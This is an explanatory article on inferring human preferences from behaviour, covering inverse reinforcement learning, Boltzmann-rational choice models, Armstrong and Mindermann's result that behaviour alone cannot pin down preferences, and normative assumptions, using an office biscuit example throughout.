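# Values and norms as candidate models in inferring human preferences

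## What does it mean to infer what someone wants?

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what a person wants from what they do. Economists have tried it with purchases since the 1930s. AI researchers took it up around the turn of the century because people find it hard to write down what they want in a form a machine can follow. But beliefs, mistakes and social rules also shape behaviour, and an observer sees only the combined result. Any system that tries to infer wants from behaviour must therefore make assumptions about these other causes.

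One way to infer what someone wants is to write out the assumptions behind the inference in full. A *candidate model* is an explicit hypothesis about a person's wants, beliefs, errors and norms that assigns a probability to each thing the person might do. A system using this approach considers several candidates, checks each against the person's behaviour, and acts on those it has not ruled out.

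Somebody at Maya's office puts out a plate of biscuits every afternoon. Maya usually takes one if several remain, but she usually leaves the last one. An AI assistant that looks after the office kitchen has a record of these choices. One afternoon, only one biscuit is left on the plate. Should the assistant offer it to her?

### From behaviour back to wants

Three ideas are easy to confuse. A *reward function* describes what someone wants by giving a numerical score to each action in each situation, so that for someone who loves biscuits, "take one" scores higher than "take none". A *policy* describes what the person would do in every situation, including those nobody has seen yet, such as Maya alone with the plate after everyone else has gone home. The *human model* is the assumed link from what a person wants to what the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is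 insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this link a planner and write the relation as $p(R) = \pi$, where the planner $p$ turns the reward function $R$ into the policy $\pi$. The planner includes all of a person's good sense and all of her biases. An observer can at best learn $\pi$, and has to guess at the $p$ and $R$ behind it.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the computer searches by trial and error for behaviour that scores well. In the inverse problem, a researcher specifies the situations a person can be in, the actions open to her and where each action leads, but not the scores. The algorithm starts with a guess at the scores. It then repeatedly uses the human model to predict how someone with those scores would behave,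 compares the prediction with the observed behaviour, and adjusts the scores to reduce the difference.

When Ng and Russell posed the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), they assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. That assumption is already a human model, and a very strict one. Suppose Maya leaves the last biscuit for weeks, then takes it one Tuesday when she is distracted. If she never makes mistakes, she can take both actions in the same situation only if they score equally, so we would have to conclude from a single lapse that she does not care either way.

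Inferring what someone wants can be useful even when copying their behaviour seems simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann give three cases where copying falls short: when the machine has to do better than the person, when it has to work somewhere new, and when people need to understand what it is doing. A kitchen assistant that copied Maya would learn to leave last biscuits alone, which wouldn't help it decide whether to offer her one. There is some evidence that inferring preferences helps. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, inferred the preferences of agents that acted imperfectly by their own standards, then computed policies that served those preferences better than the agents had. They could do this because they assumed the imperfection took a particular form.

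### Allowing for mistakes

The form they assumed is the one most of the field uses. A *Boltzmann-rational* person chooses better options with exponentially higher probability, so that mistakes are random and costly ones are rare. If $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of options and $r(c)$ the reward of option $c$, the probability of choosing $c$ is

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

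The number $\beta$ is the rationality parameter. At zero, the person picks at random, so her choices carry no information about what she wants. As $\beta$ grows, the probability that she picks the best option approaches one, and in the limit she is the faultless chooser of the original definition. At values in between, what Maya did on Tuesday, when she was distracted, is only a little surprising.

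Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive this curve from the single assumption that a person's choices fall short of the best option by a certain amount on average. The Boltzmann distribution is the one that adds the least further information to that assumption (the maximum-entropy distribution), and the more shortfall she tolerates, the lower her $\beta$. It is therefore a reasonable default for an observer who knows how careful a person is but nothing about the kind of mistakes she makes, and a much less reasonable one when the mistakes have a pattern.

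Jeon and colleagues also show that the formula covers many kinds of behaviour. A person who compares two robot movements chooses between those two, while a person who demonstrates a task implicitly chooses from every movement she could have shown. Switching a robot off is also a choice, because she could have let it continue, and the robot can infer that whatever it was about to do had a lower reward than stopping. But nobody observes an implicit set of options, and a system that gets the set wrong may get the reward wrong too. In Maya's case, the inference depends heavily on whether she ever thought of the last biscuit as something she could take.

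### Weighing the candidates

Once each candidate gives a probability to what the person does, Bayes' rule turns the record into a verdict on the candidates. In words: a candidate's probability after the evidence is proportional to its probability beforehand multiplied by the probability it gave to what actually happened. For a candidate $M$ and data $D$,

$$P(M \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid M)\,P(M)}{\sum_{M' \in \mathcal{H}} P(D \mid M')\,P(M')}$$

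The prior, $P(M)$, is the credence the system gives $M$ before it sees the data. The likelihood, $P(D \mid M)$, is the probability of the data if $M$ is true, and it comes from the human model. The *posterior*, $P(M \mid D)$, is the system's credence in $M$ after it sees the data. The denominator sums over the *hypothesis space* $\mathcal{H}$, the set of all candidates the system can consider, so that the posteriors add up to one. A candidate that predicts the data poorly can therefore still have a high posterior if its rivals predict the data even worse.

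The rule allows candidates that include more than a reward function. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) defines each candidate person by what she wants, what she believes about the world, how much, if at all, she overvalues the immediate future, whether she foresees her own temptations, and how noisy her choices are. The posterior is then a distribution over combinations of these. If a person walks to a noodle shop and finds it closed, the model can explain the walk by a strong liking for noodles and a false belief about the opening hours. A model without beliefs could explain the walk only as a mistake.

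### Three accounts of Maya

For Maya, consider three candidates.

- **Candidate A.** She is indifferent to biscuits.
- **Candidate B.** She likes biscuits, and she accepts a norm against taking the last one.
- **Candidate C.** She likes biscuits and wants the last one too, but a shyness that she regrets holds her back.

Candidate A fits Maya's behaviour poorly. An indifferent person gives "take" and "leave" the same score, so the Boltzmann formula makes them equally likely however many biscuits remain, but Maya's habits depend on the number. Candidates B and C both fit. They differ in what stops her from taking a biscuit, and we can distinguish them by asking what would change her behaviour.

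A *value* is a consideration a person cares about, such as fairness or wealth, or in this modest case the taste of biscuits. Modellers often write it as one weighted part of the reward function. Values trade off against each other, so behaviour shifts when the stakes do: put out better biscuits and Maya takes them more often, put out stale ones and she stops. (The word has a second technical life. As Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, points out, reinforcement learning uses "value" for a numerical estimate of future reward, and papers on human feedback do not always keep this apart from the moral sense.)

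A *belief* affects behaviour through what the person thinks is true. If Maya turns down the biscuits because she thinks they contain nuts, reading on the packet that they don't changes what she does without changing what she wants.

A *norm* is a rule, shared in a group, that forbids or requires some behaviour whatever the individual wants. In the simplest version, a norm against taking the last biscuit holds however good the biscuit is, but it may not apply in different company, and it doesn't apply if there is a second biscuit on the plate. The economist Amartya Sen described a case very similar to Maya's, in which a dinner guest declines the last apple in the basket and takes nothing, but would happily take an apple if there were two. Adding an apple reverses her choice between an apple and nothing, which looks inconsistent if we consider only the choices themselves. Sen (1993), in *Internal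 Consistency of Choice*, concluded that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, formalised the example by writing a norm as a list of pairs, each made up of a menu and an option that one must not choose from that menu. As in Candidate B, the guest's preferences only have to rank the options the norm allows, so a steady preference for an apple over nothing explains both choices.

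A *bias* is a systematic deviation from what a person would choose by her own standards. Random error averages out over many observations, but a bias pushes the same way every time, so it can be mistaken for a preference. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that treats her lapses as random error will find too many of them to explain that way and infer that she wants to smoke. It will predict her next cigarette very well but be wrong about what she values. In Candidate C, Maya is in the smoker's position, with shyness in place of craving.

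### Whose mistake is it?

But Maya's shyness might be a preference for a quiet life rather than a bias. The statement that she usually leaves the last biscuit is a *descriptive* assumption about what people do, and anyone who watches her can check it. The statement that she fails to get what she wants by leaving it is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, an assumption about what counts as a want and what counts as a mistake, which observed behaviour alone cannot establish. They connect it to David Hume's argument that facts about what is the case cannot yield a conclusion about what ought to be without a further premise. They also prove that a general preference for simple explanations cannot supply that premise.

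Even models that look purely statistical contain normative assumptions. A modeller who uses a Boltzmann model to treat Maya's Tuesday biscuit as noise has classed eating it as an error, and a different modeller could have classed it as a craving she had every reason to indulge. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people constantly make such judgements about each other and often agree. They argue that people agree because they already share normative assumptions. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to give a machine the same assumptions, though it doesn't identify them.

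The assistant still has to decide what to do with the biscuit. If candidate B is right, putting the plate in front of Maya while her colleagues watch would force her to either break a rule she accepts or refuse in public. It would be better to offer the biscuit to the whole room or leave it alone. If candidate C is right, putting the plate in front of her is kind, because it helps her get something she wants despite an obstacle she would be glad to be rid of. An assistant that wrongly assumes B will keep respecting scruples she doesn't have. Wrongly assuming C seems worse, because the assistant would then try to train her out of a norm she endorses. If both candidates assign the same probabilities to what she does at the plate, watching her there for another month won't show which one is right.

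### Where such inference is in use

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning as of 2023. The system learned from navigation users' trips how travellers trade off journey time, distance, road type and other features, on a network of some 200 million road segments. It scores each segment, so the same scores work for every destination, whereas a copied policy would need separate instructions for each. Compared with a hand-designed scoring, the learned one produced suggested routes that exactly matched the routes travelled 15.9% more often for driving and 24.1% more often for two-wheelers. For driving worldwide, the match rate rose from about 43% of trips to just under 50%. This is a solid gain in predicting behaviour, but the smoker example is a reason for caution about reading it as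 anything more. The system treats a driver who sticks to a slow road out of habit as someone who likes that road.

Chatbots are the more familiar case. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe the writing of text as a reinforcement learning problem with one piece missing. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next fragment of a word, and the consequence is the longer text. Nothing in the world hands out a score for being helpful, so developers have to learn one from human data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better, and developers train a *reward model*, usually a language model altered to produce a single number, to predict the picks. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, gives the standard formula, named after Bradley and Terry, for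 the probability that a judge prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}}$$

This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and $\beta$ set to one. The developers then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons are much easier to provide than demonstrations, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would like to see from a machine.

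Developers still use this practice, but it is only part of how they train their models. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks it uses crowd workers for. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage of training, says that preference tuning gives a model taste, but that developers often skip it for reasoning and agent work, where a program can check the result. Some methods train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

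When the signal comes from people's comparisons, the Boltzmann formula is the human model, and it has no term for norms, false beliefs or biases. If raters reliably favour a confident tone over a correct answer, the reward model will score confidence as something people want.

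## Why is behaviour not enough to reveal preferences?

Suppose the assistant in Maya's office had watched her until it could predict what she would do in any situation, including whether she would take the last biscuit when she is alone, when she has skipped lunch, or when her manager is in the room. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even an observer that knows a person's whole policy and how the world responds to her actions cannot work out what she wants.

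Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every score in a reward function changes neither which action is best nor the person's preferences, so it does no harm. Sometimes reward functions that represent different preferences all make the observed behaviour optimal, and watching the same person in other settings helps. Economists met a similar problem in the 1990s. Their models explain choices by rewards, beliefs about where each action leads, and how heavily a person discounts the future. Choices alone do not determine all three, a finding that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces to Hotz and Miller in 1993. For example, if we increase each action's score by the improvement it brings in the person's future prospects, we get a new reward function but exactly the same behaviour. But these results concern people who choose well, or well apart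 from random noise. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens when the observer doesn't know how good the person is at getting what she wants.

### Any want fits any behaviour

A planner $p$ turns a reward function $R$ into a policy $\pi$. A pair $(p, R)$ is *compatible* with Maya if $p(R)$ is the policy she follows. The paper's first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ with $p(R) = \pi$.

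Any reward function is compatible with a policy $\pi$, because we can choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs $\pi$. Suppose we claim that Maya most wants to become a champion swimmer. We can choose a human model in which someone with that ambition comes to the office every day, takes a biscuit when several remain, and never goes near a pool. This model is absurd, but it is consistent with everything Maya does.

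Bayes' rule does not help, because it needs the probability of the behaviour given each reward function, and that is an average over human models:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

The last factor is the observer's prior over human models. Without it, no reward function gives the behaviour a definite probability, so the behaviour cannot be evidence for one reward function over another.

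Perhaps a cautious machine could do without knowing, and look for a policy that is tolerable whatever Maya wants. To see how far that gets, let $V_R^{\pi}(s)$ be the total reward, by the scores in $R$, that a policy $\pi$ can expect to collect from situation $s$, and let $V_R^{*}(s)$ be the most that any policy could collect. The *regret* of the policy is the difference:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R)(s) = V_R^{*}(s) - V_R^{\pi}(s)$$

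Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for machines whose reward signal is corrupt. For any policy $\pi$,

$$\max_{R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R)(s) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)(s)$$

Whatever the machine does, there is some reward function by which its policy is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake. For example, an assistant with no idea whether Maya loves or hates biscuits can do no better than toss a coin. The bound holds because, for the reward function with the widest gap between its best and worst policies, whatever a policy loses under that function it gains under the function's exact negative. The policy's regrets under the two functions therefore always add up to the whole gap, so one of them must be at least half of it.

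This is a worst case over every possible reward function, including many that no human has ever had. We could use common sense to rule out most of them, along with the human models needed to support them. Occam's razor is the obvious general rule to try if we want to do the same without checking each one by hand.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the right account

Scientists routinely solve this kind of problem when they draw the simplest of the infinitely many curves that pass through a set of measurements. A *simplicity prior* makes this preference precise. The complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it (its Kolmogorov complexity), and every extra bit of length halves the prior probability. This gets rid of the swimmer, because describing an ambition that plays no part in what Maya does takes extra bits. But the replacements are no better.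 Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs, which they call degenerate, that all reproduce Maya's behaviour perfectly.

| Pair | Human model | Reward function | The resulting account of Maya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Outputs her policy whatever the reward function | Zero for everything | She wants nothing and acts from habit |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate score | One for whatever she does, zero for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does, and always succeeds |
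| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate score | Minus one for whatever she does, zero for anything else | She wants to avoid exactly what she does, and always fails |

These accounts are also about as short as any account of Maya can be. A very short program can recover the policy from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward function, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a very short program can also build a degenerate pair from the policy. For the greedy pair, it only has to assign a reward of one to whichever action Maya would take. The complexity of all three pairs is therefore within a small constant of the minimum.

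The proof assumes that the programming language can express these simple operations briefly, because complexity always depends on the language. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the correct account of Maya, and Occam's razor would then favour that account, but they would already have to know the correct account to design the language.

The correct account of a person's preferences also has a rival that fits her behaviour equally well. For any planner $p$, define $-p$ as the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then $-p(-R) = p(R)$, because the two minus signs cancel. So if the correct account is that Maya likes biscuits and is fairly good at getting what she likes, another account fits equally well, on which she hates biscuits and is fairly good at getting what she hates. The two differ in complexity by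 at most a small constant. The reversed account is probably longer, because it has two extra minus signs, so a simplicity prior would favour the correct one. But a few bits would make the reversed account less likely by a factor of only perhaps ten or a hundred, which is a small margin when acting on that account would mean doing the opposite of everything she wants.

Other measures of simplicity do little better. One could penalise slow programs as well as long ones, but the indifferent pair runs as fast as the policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann show how to speed up the other two pairs if the planner can read the reward function's source code. Limiting the complexity of only the reward function or only the planner fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial half. Requiring both halves to be about equally complex would rule out all three pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann reply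 that one could then split the situations into two groups, use the indifferent account in one and the greedy account in the other, and so divide the complexity between planner and reward function in any proportion.

### The part that is not a theorem

These results don't settle how complex the *reasonable* account of Maya is, the one that agrees with human judgement about where she is rational and where she makes mistakes. If it were the shortest account, Occam's razor would still find it. Armstrong and Mindermann think it is far from the shortest, but this is a conjecture, supported mostly by qualitative arguments. It would be hard to prove without a formal definition of "reasonable", which would itself be most of a solution.

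The argument starts from how much detail such an account needs. In the anchoring bias, an irrelevant number changes what people will pay. In one well-known experiment, that number was the last digits of their own social security number. The human model has to specify how strong this bias is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how much it varies from person to person. From a reasonable account of Maya, we could calculate how far she falls short of her own best in every situation she might face. With a degenerate account, the same calculation gives zero in every situation, or a single constant in the anti-greedy case.

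They then argue that the behaviour does not already contain this detail, because people who see the same behaviour explain it differently. In 1984, Joan Miller found systematic differences between American and Indian explanations of the same actions. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people break a standard axiom of decision theory. Some participants changed their minds when Slovic and Tversky argued for one of the answers. People's reports of their own values also change with the order of the questions, and people are partly unaware of their own biases. If the account of Maya depends on the judge's culture and on whom the judge has just been talking to, some of the information in it does not come from Maya's behaviour.

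This evidence shows that judgements of rationality vary, although Armstrong and Mindermann naturally chose cases where people disagree. It counts against the idea that there is only one reasonable account, but it does not show how long the reasonable accounts are. Armstrong and Mindermann's remaining argument is that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple recipe for separating wants from errors. They call this argument indicative, not a proof.

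The reasoning also has a gap, because a reasonable account may be very complex without being more complex than the shortest program for Maya's policy. That program must be enormous too, since it has to reproduce everything she would ever do. It might work by representing wants and pursuing them imperfectly, in which case the reasonable account would add little complexity. Physics offers some encouragement here. One could "explain" the history of the universe with a single law stating that this history happens, but the real laws compress the record so well that the single law is no simpler. Nobody knows whether wants and errors compress human behaviour in the same way, since that depends on how brains work. A defender of the conjecture can answer that the program would have to yield a map of Maya's mistakes as well as her behaviour, and that no one has found a short way to get from the behaviour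 to the map. That is a fair point about the burden of proof, but it leaves the conjecture unproved. Armstrong and Mindermann have established only that simplicity does not guarantee finding the reasonable account.

### Alice's call

Armstrong's *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences* uses an example, developed by Xavier O'Rourke, in which none of the rival accounts is silly, whereas the ones discussed so far can seem too silly to worry about.

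In the paper's version, Alice and Bob are the last two players in a hand of Texas hold'em. The five shared cards include two tens and a king, and Alice holds two more kings, which gives her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is very unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice can call, in which case the better hand takes the money, or she can fold and lose. She may want to win money, or she may want Bob and think that winning big would put him in a receptive mood. In this hand, the reward functions for these two motives are exact opposites.

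| | She judges by the cards and expects to win | She judges by Bob's confidence and expects to lose |
|---|---|---|
| **She wants the money** | Call | Fold |
| **She wants Bob to win** | Fold | Call |

Alice calls. This eliminates two of the four combinations, but both possible wants survive, and so do both possible beliefs.

Armstrong thinks that neither asking Alice nor watching what she does later is sure to reveal her preferences. People have excellent reasons to mislead others about poker strategy and sexual attraction. Her behaviour during the rest of the evening could also be ambiguous. An Alice who wants Bob might have played hard up to now so that he would enjoy beating a worthy opponent, and an Alice who wants money might still go home with Bob as a consolation prize. Armstrong accepts that a wider view would probably separate these four combinations, but then we should also consider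 more things that Alice might believe and want. For instance, she might dislike risk, or want some mixture of Bob and the money.

The two differ in how Alice reaches her decision. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for her. In one, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* one half. Both programs output "call", but anyone who reads them will have little doubt about what each Alice wants.

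That confidence depends on the labels being right, and nothing in the program guarantees that a variable somebody named "chance of winning" represents that chance. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* discusses a quantity in Alice's program that rises when Bob looks confident. If it is her estimate of how good his cards are, we can infer what she wants. If she regards Bob as a habitual bluffer, a high value means that she expects him to have a poor hand, and the same line of code implies that she wants the opposite. The question of what connects a symbol inside a system to the thing it stands for is called the *symbol grounding problem*. Armstrong suggests checking how the quantity behaves in other situations. If Alice raises it whenever Bob turns out to have held good cards, it probably is an estimate of his cards. If Alice is human, the symbols are somewhere in her brain, and nobody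 has labelled them.

### How much is missing?

Armstrong later gave a shorter argument for this. A person's preferences and biases together contain more information than her behaviour, or even her full policy. To deduce them from the policy, we therefore have to add information in the form of normative assumptions.

*Toy model of preference bias and extra information* gives a small example that lets us count what is missing. A buyer bids for chocolate at an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, so it makes sense to bid what the chocolate is worth to her. The chocolate is either milk, which the auctioneer describes as sweet, or dark, which he describes as sour. Before each sale he also mentions a random number, either 60 or 0. She bids €50 for milk and €40 for dark after hearing 60, but €30 and €20 after hearing 0.

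Her bids may follow the number because of the anchoring bias, or because she enjoys naming a price close to a number she has just heard enough to pay for it. She may bid more for milk because she prefers it. Alternatively, she may prefer dark but have a bias that makes her bid too much for anything "sweet" and too little for anything "sour", or she may prefer dark and yet actually enjoy a chocolate more when someone calls it sweet. Combining the two explanations of the first pattern with the three of the second gives six accounts, all with identical bids. Choosing between them takes $\log_2 6$, or about 2.6, bits of information that the bids do not contain. With a real person there would be many more accounts, because every further bias that we could equally well describe as a taste doubles their number and adds another bit.

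The information argument is easier to accept than the argument from complexity, but it establishes less, because it shows only that something has to be added to behaviour. Concluding that Occam's razor would add the wrong thing still requires the conjecture.

### Where the missing assumptions could come from

People constantly judge each other's rationality, usually in passing thoughts such as "he's being silly" or "she's angry". In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, Armstrong treats these thoughts as fragments of people's mental models of themselves and others, and treats the various proposed normative assumptions as ways of accessing those fragments. A machine could look for signs of regret and surprise, trust what people tell it in certain circumstances, or somehow examine their mental models directly.

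Regret reveals a mismatch between how things went and how the person wanted or expected them to go. If Maya mutters that she should have taken the biscuit, and the assistant assumes that such remarks are accurate, it has a reason to favour Candidate C, the shyness that she regrets. Armstrong tries out this assumption in his *Normative assumptions* post on regret, in which someone receives either a sword or an iPhone at random. She says she is happy if she gets the sword and unhappy if she gets the phone. An observer who assumes that these remarks are accurate can conclude that she values the sword more. Otherwise, she may just like saying those words on those occasions.

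The observer still can't conclude that she is rational. A completely anti-rational person might want the sword, want to lie about wanting it, and lie so badly that she says the same thing. To make progress, we have to let her do things that raise or lower her chance of getting the sword. If she repeatedly tries to get it and then says she is glad to have it, the simplest explanation is that she is rational. Occam's razor is therefore useful, provided we first make a normative assumption.

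But people express regret for many reasons, and may hide it from a beloved relative who has just given them a phone. The assumption must therefore specify when to believe people, and Armstrong concedes that a complicated specification would cancel the benefit of the simplicity prior.

Much the same difficulty arises if the machine relies on people's statements in general, because people lie and are often wrong about themselves. Developers could train a system to recognise lies from labelled examples, but the labels would also be human statements. The best we can do is choose circumstances in which people are more likely to be truthful. For example, a relaxed and sober person confiding in an impersonal computer is more likely to tell the truth than a worker whose job is insecure, speaking on a stage in front of the whole office. But we know this from our own models of people, so we are already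 relying on the models we wanted to extract.

Armstrong's *Normative assumptions* post on emotions and narratives illustrates how much we rely on these models. It describes three experiments in which something shifts the price that people offer. In the first it is a random number, and in the second it is whether the seller insults or compliments them. The third is like the second, except that the participants know the exchange will be broadcast to the world. Armstrong regards the shift as a bias in the first experiment, perfectly rational in the third, and somewhere in between in the second. Most readers will probably agree, although the behaviour is the same each time, because they think that public humiliation matters to people and random numbers don't. This is a thought experiment, not data, but it is hard to see how anyone could reach that verdict from the prices alone.

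Direct access to people's mental models would let an observer attribute different preferences to two people who behave identically, such as the two versions of Alice. The theorem would not rule this out, because it applies only to what an observer can learn from a policy. Such access would also require us to solve the symbol grounding problem for the human brain.

### Building a utility function out of fragments

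In 2019 Armstrong turned this last idea into a research agenda. He aimed to construct a utility function for a particular person at a particular time, which would assign a number to every way the world (and the person) could be. He would build it from *partial preferences*, which are comparisons within the person's mental model between two situations that differ in only one respect, such as "I wish I was rich". Each is weighted by how strongly the person holds it. People have at most a few partial preferences in mind at once, so the system would also have to know how the person would respond to short hypothetical questions. Long questions are risky because they can create preferences she did not have before. Armstrong acknowledges that counting these comparisons as a person's preferences is a normative assumption.

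One step of the procedure shows how the fragments combine. Suppose Maya prefers a biscuit to an apple, an apple to nothing, and a biscuit to nothing, each with a weight of one. Under the rule in *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences*, each comparison pulls its two outcomes towards being one unit apart. They cannot all succeed, because two steps of one unit would put the biscuit two units above nothing. The rule therefore selects the utilities that make the squared misses add up to as little as possible. If $x$ is the size of each of the two smaller steps, the total is

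$$2(1 - x)^2 + (1 - 2x)^2$$

This is smallest when $x = 2/3$, which puts the biscuit $4/3$ of a unit above nothing, a compromise between the two units from the chain of comparisons and the one unit from the direct comparison.

People also have *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about their preferences, such as a wish to be more generous. In Armstrong's scheme these raise or lower the weights of the preferences beneath them. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the idea to an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. Its partial preferences are mostly about which object belongs in which bin, but sloppy training has also made it dislike seeing objects move along the conveyor belt. When Armstrong combines these preferences, he gets a utility function with an odd extra term, which assigns a blue egg more value at some points on the belt than on the floor.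 The robot also has a meta-preference that only the bins should matter. This is strong enough to reduce the weights of the only two partial preferences unrelated to bins to zero, so the extra term disappears.

This seems a sensible way to treat the robot, but Armstrong made up the robot's preferences and assumed that its symbols already had clear meanings. Finding partial preferences in a real brain would be much harder and involve further assumptions. For example, when Maya imagines what her manager would like her to do, her brain contains a model of the manager's preferences, and the system must not mistake them for hers. Armstrong thought the approach had a somewhat better than 10% chance of leading to a safe AI, though he was nearly certain that some of the ideas would be useful elsewhere.

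### Would watching more settle it?

We could test whether Maya is merely shy or accepts a norm against taking the last biscuit by leaving her alone in a kitchen with only one biscuit left. If she is merely shy, she will take it, and if she accepts the norm, she may not. But this test depends on our assumption that people are shy only when others are present. An observer who assumed nothing could always make either explanation fit the result by adding a claim about how Maya behaves when she is alone in a kitchen.

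Armstrong considers a similar experiment for the chocolate auction, in which the buyer chooses the number that the auctioneer mentions. If she really enjoys bidding close to a number she has heard, she should choose 0 and enjoy naming a low price. If she has an anchoring bias and knows it, she should choose the price she meant to bid anyway. If she chooses that price, we can still say she enjoys bidding close to the number, but only by giving her another strange taste. *Toy model of preference bias and extra information* argues that this extra taste looks strange only to someone who already assumes a good deal about people, for example that they want money and are reasonably efficient at getting it. The theorem covers every such experiment because it starts from complete knowledge of what the person would do.

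He is right about an observer with no assumptions, but no actual system is in that position. Once somebody has restricted the list of candidates, observations can eliminate many of them, especially if the observations are varied. A restricted list is not enough, however, if the evidence is all of one kind. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof about passive records. Suppose two possible worlds would produce the same record of a person's life, but she would want the machine to do different things in each. A procedure that uses only the record behaves identically in both worlds, so its chances of being right in each cannot add up to more than one. In at least one of them, it is therefore wrong at least half the time, however long the record. As the paper notes, this does not rule out learning someone's preferences, because the proof requires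 the two records to be the same, and a well-chosen question may make them differ.

Behaviour is limited evidence even when an agent makes no mistakes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an AI system that always chooses what it believes to be best, and whose beliefs about the effects of its decisions are accurate in the setting where we observe it. The observer can also see how well each outcome serves the system's goal. In the paper's example, the system chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also influences. Suppose it then has to treat patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. Two internal models could both fit everything observed so far but imply different answers about which treatment is better for these patients. The paper's formulas let an observer rule out a decision in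 some cases, but not in this one. So knowing what an agent wants is not enough to predict its choices in new circumstances if its beliefs remain hidden, and there is no reason to think people are easier to predict.

Conversely, if we know what someone wants, we can use their behaviour to infer what they believe. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes research on professional tennis players that assigned a reward of one for winning a game and zero for losing it. The researchers assumed that players want to win rather than inferring it from their serves. With some restrictions on the form the beliefs could take, they recovered what servers believed about how their serving strategy affected their chances. Similarly, a 2017 study by Milliken and Hollinger, cited in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), estimated a person's expertise at a driving task by assuming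 that hitting obstacles is undesirable.

### People manage it every day

Maya's colleagues probably have a fair idea of whether she is shy. The theorem that preferences can't be inferred from behaviour alone applies to them too, so they must be relying on normative assumptions that people share. Armstrong optimistically concludes from this that nobody needs to derive the right normative assumptions from first principles if we can extract the ones people already use.

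Extracting these assumptions is the same kind of problem as inferring preferences. What Maya's colleagues assume about people shows only in what they say and do, and a system needs assumptions to interpret that as well. The main advantage is that one set of assumptions would serve for everyone, whereas learning Maya's preferences tells us little about the next person's. But a system that judges people as people do will repeat their mistakes. If the whole office mistakes Maya's scruple for shyness, the assistant will too.

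Armstrong has also suggested that a system that already understood human concepts might need only an instruction to read a collection of psychology research and take it as roughly true. This is more practical than it once was, since language models have read a great deal of psychology and can explain why most people consider anchoring a bias. It is also consistent with the theorem, because the instruction is itself a normative assumption. The instruction is very short but refers to a very long text, so people would no longer have to write out the contents themselves.

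This reply probably reduces the problem more than the others considered here, but it still leaves the system with decisions to make. Psychologists disagree about what is rational, as the history of the Allais paradox shows, and "roughly" does not specify which of them to disbelieve. Their findings are also mostly about people in general. A study of social anxiety might give the assistant good reason to think that shyness often stops people from taking things they want, but it would not show whether Maya regards her own reluctance as shyness or as good manners.

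## How are values, beliefs and biases written as candidate models?

To check an assumption such as "shyness holds people back" against behaviour, we must first turn it into probabilities for what a person will do. The most direct way is to write a short program that makes decisions the way the person supposedly does, with her wants, beliefs and weaknesses as adjustable settings. Each combination of settings is a candidate model. Evans and colleagues wrote such a program to model how false beliefs and temptation keep people from getting what they want.

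### Temptation on the way to lunch

Their simulated person walks around a *gridworld*, a small map divided into squares, looking for somewhere to eat. The map has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. She moves one square at a time, so every step is a choice that an observer can use as evidence.

The program represents temptation by *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its full worth. The number $k$ sets how strongly she discounts. If $k$ is one and each step is a day, she takes 100 dollars today over 110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's money feels like 55. If the same two sums are 30 and 31 days away, she prefers the 110. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the 100.

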